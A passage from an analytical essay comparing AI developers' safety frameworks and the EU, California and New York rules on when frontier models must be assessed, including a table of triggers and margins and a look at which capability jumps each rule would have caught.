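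The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the expected pace of progress. Four days earlier, Cotra had concluded from METR's public report and the wording of the policy that the threshold had already been crossed. She works at METR but wrote in her own name and had not seen the unredacted evidence.

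Cotra's reading is reasonable if METR's central estimate is right, since the policy requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic's version is easier to defend, because plausible estimates of the acceleration ranged from a factor of about 1.3 to 3. The disagreement has little effect on what Anthropic must do now, since an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. It matters more for judging how late Anthropic was to recognise that the threshold had been crossed. If the July models had crossed it, Anthropic recognised this at least 118 days later, and its models, improving at twice their old pace, would have gained about 9 points in that time.

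The best part of the rule is that it lets the company act on expectations. Faster research shows up in benchmark scores only after it has produced a model, so a rule based on observation alone would always be late. But outsiders can't check an expectation. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for future models but couldn't share them because of the redactions. Zinner points out that Anthropic's filing doesn't give the size or date of the expected acceleration.

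Meeting the threshold calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development that AI systems analyse for threats, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, and external review of the Risk Reports. It doesn't require Anthropic to pause, but the company has promised to delay development if it is clearly ahead of every competitor and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It has made a similar promise for cases where all relevant competitors can make such a case and it can't.

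Anthropic had at least started some of the slow work early. According to its update log, the planned security research projects were under way by April 2, seven months before it declared the threshold met. Starting before the threshold is met is right if tails are heavy and warnings may come too late. Anthropic also wrote in version 3.4 that it might be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger less demanding measures. Based on its system cards, a threshold at 1.5 times the old pace would have given it at least six weeks' warning in the autumn of 2026.

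### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the law

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began with compute triggers. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

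Both companies have since dropped those numbers. OpenAI's April 2025 framework applies to frontier models it plans to release, agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only OpenAI's own staff use them, and updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework uses alert levels, which are test results indicating that a model could reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. If the pace of progress makes the buffer between the two levels too small, the company can test more often or change the alert level. In September 2025, it extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for AI research.

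GovAI describes these company policies as a foundation for the European Union's AI Act and for two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The European Union's Code of Practice contains the most detailed rules on margins. California's law requires developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, and New York's takes a similar approach.

| Rule | What triggers an assessment or report | Regular interval | Margin |
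|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Public release of a significantly more capable model, or a finding that an internal model is significantly riskier | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | No number |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Planned release of a frontier model, a much stronger internal agent, or an unexpectedly large gain | None fixed | No number |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Alert levels on early-warning tests | None fixed | Enough to last until the next tests |
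| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Full assessment before a model goes on the market, and lighter tests at points the developer chooses | Updated report at least every 6 months for the most capable models | Required, but the developer sets the size |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Summary of risks from internal use every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule | None |
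| New York's RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | Release of a frontier model | Yearly review of the developer's safety plan | None |

Under the EU Code, the safety margin must account for improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to elicit a model's full capability, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. These are close to what a developer would need to calculate a margin. But the Code does not specify an acceptable probability of crossing a threshold, so two developers could comply with margins as different as the 9.2 and 31.6 points in the earlier examples.

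Google DeepMind's rule is the only one in the table that explicitly links the buffer to the pace of progress. It should work well when progress accelerates over several models, but it can't help with a single very large jump, because the pace of earlier models would not have shown that a wider buffer was needed.

The state laws rely on weaker assumptions about jumps because they mainly require disclosure. They don't require a developer to keep any distance from a threshold or to set its thresholds at a particular level. They help with estimating tails mainly by giving governments and researchers more data, including, in California, some information about models that the public can't use.

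### Which jumps would the rules have caught?

The old compute triggers would have given different results for the first reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 8.1 ECI points above GPT-4o, the company's previous record-setting model. In the same illustrative conversion, this equals a 3.5-fold increase in effective compute, which would have triggered OpenAI's twofold rule but not Anthropic's fourfold rule or Google DeepMind's sixfold one. OpenAI's trigger for a major algorithmic breakthrough would have applied regardless of the score. None of the later rules includes a new method as a trigger.

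Claude Mythos Preview's step from Opus 4.6 was also about 8.1 points, so by itself it would have fallen just short of the fourfold trigger in version 2 of Anthropic's policy. Measurement error could easily have put it on either side of that trigger. Anthropic tested the model thoroughly anyway, but a stricter trigger would have required it to. Under the looser wording of version 3.4, Anthropic would probably have had to count such a model as significantly more capable, given how it described the jump.

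The timing is less certain. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 42 days before the announcement. If the July 2026 rules had applied and Anthropic had recognised the greater risk on the first day, it would have had to publish an analysis by March 26. If Anthropic had taken more than 12 days to recognise the risk, the deadline would have fallen after the announcement.

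Some models are never released. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reports that the August Risk Report described an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release. A release-based rule would miss such a jump, however large. Anthropic's 30-day rule and OpenAI's rule for internal agents could catch it, and California's periodic summaries could at least inform the state government.

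Claude Opus 5 was far better at developing exploits than Opus 4.8, but about as capable in general as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already released. Version 3.4 has no threshold for cyber attacks, so a jump confined to cyber capability would not by itself trigger a separate risk analysis. Version 2.2 had no formal threshold either, but it committed Anthropic to testing for cyber attacks and assessing them continually. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU Code all include cyber attacks among the risks that developers must assess.

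Capability tests don't show whether safeguards work, however well the tests are timed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed a gap in the classifiers meant to block help with known chemical and biological weapons. The gap had lasted eleven months before the company noticed it, almost twice the longest permitted interval between Risk Reports. A wider capability margin would not have helped, because Anthropic already treated its leading models as able to assist with such weapons and relied on the classifiers to block that help.
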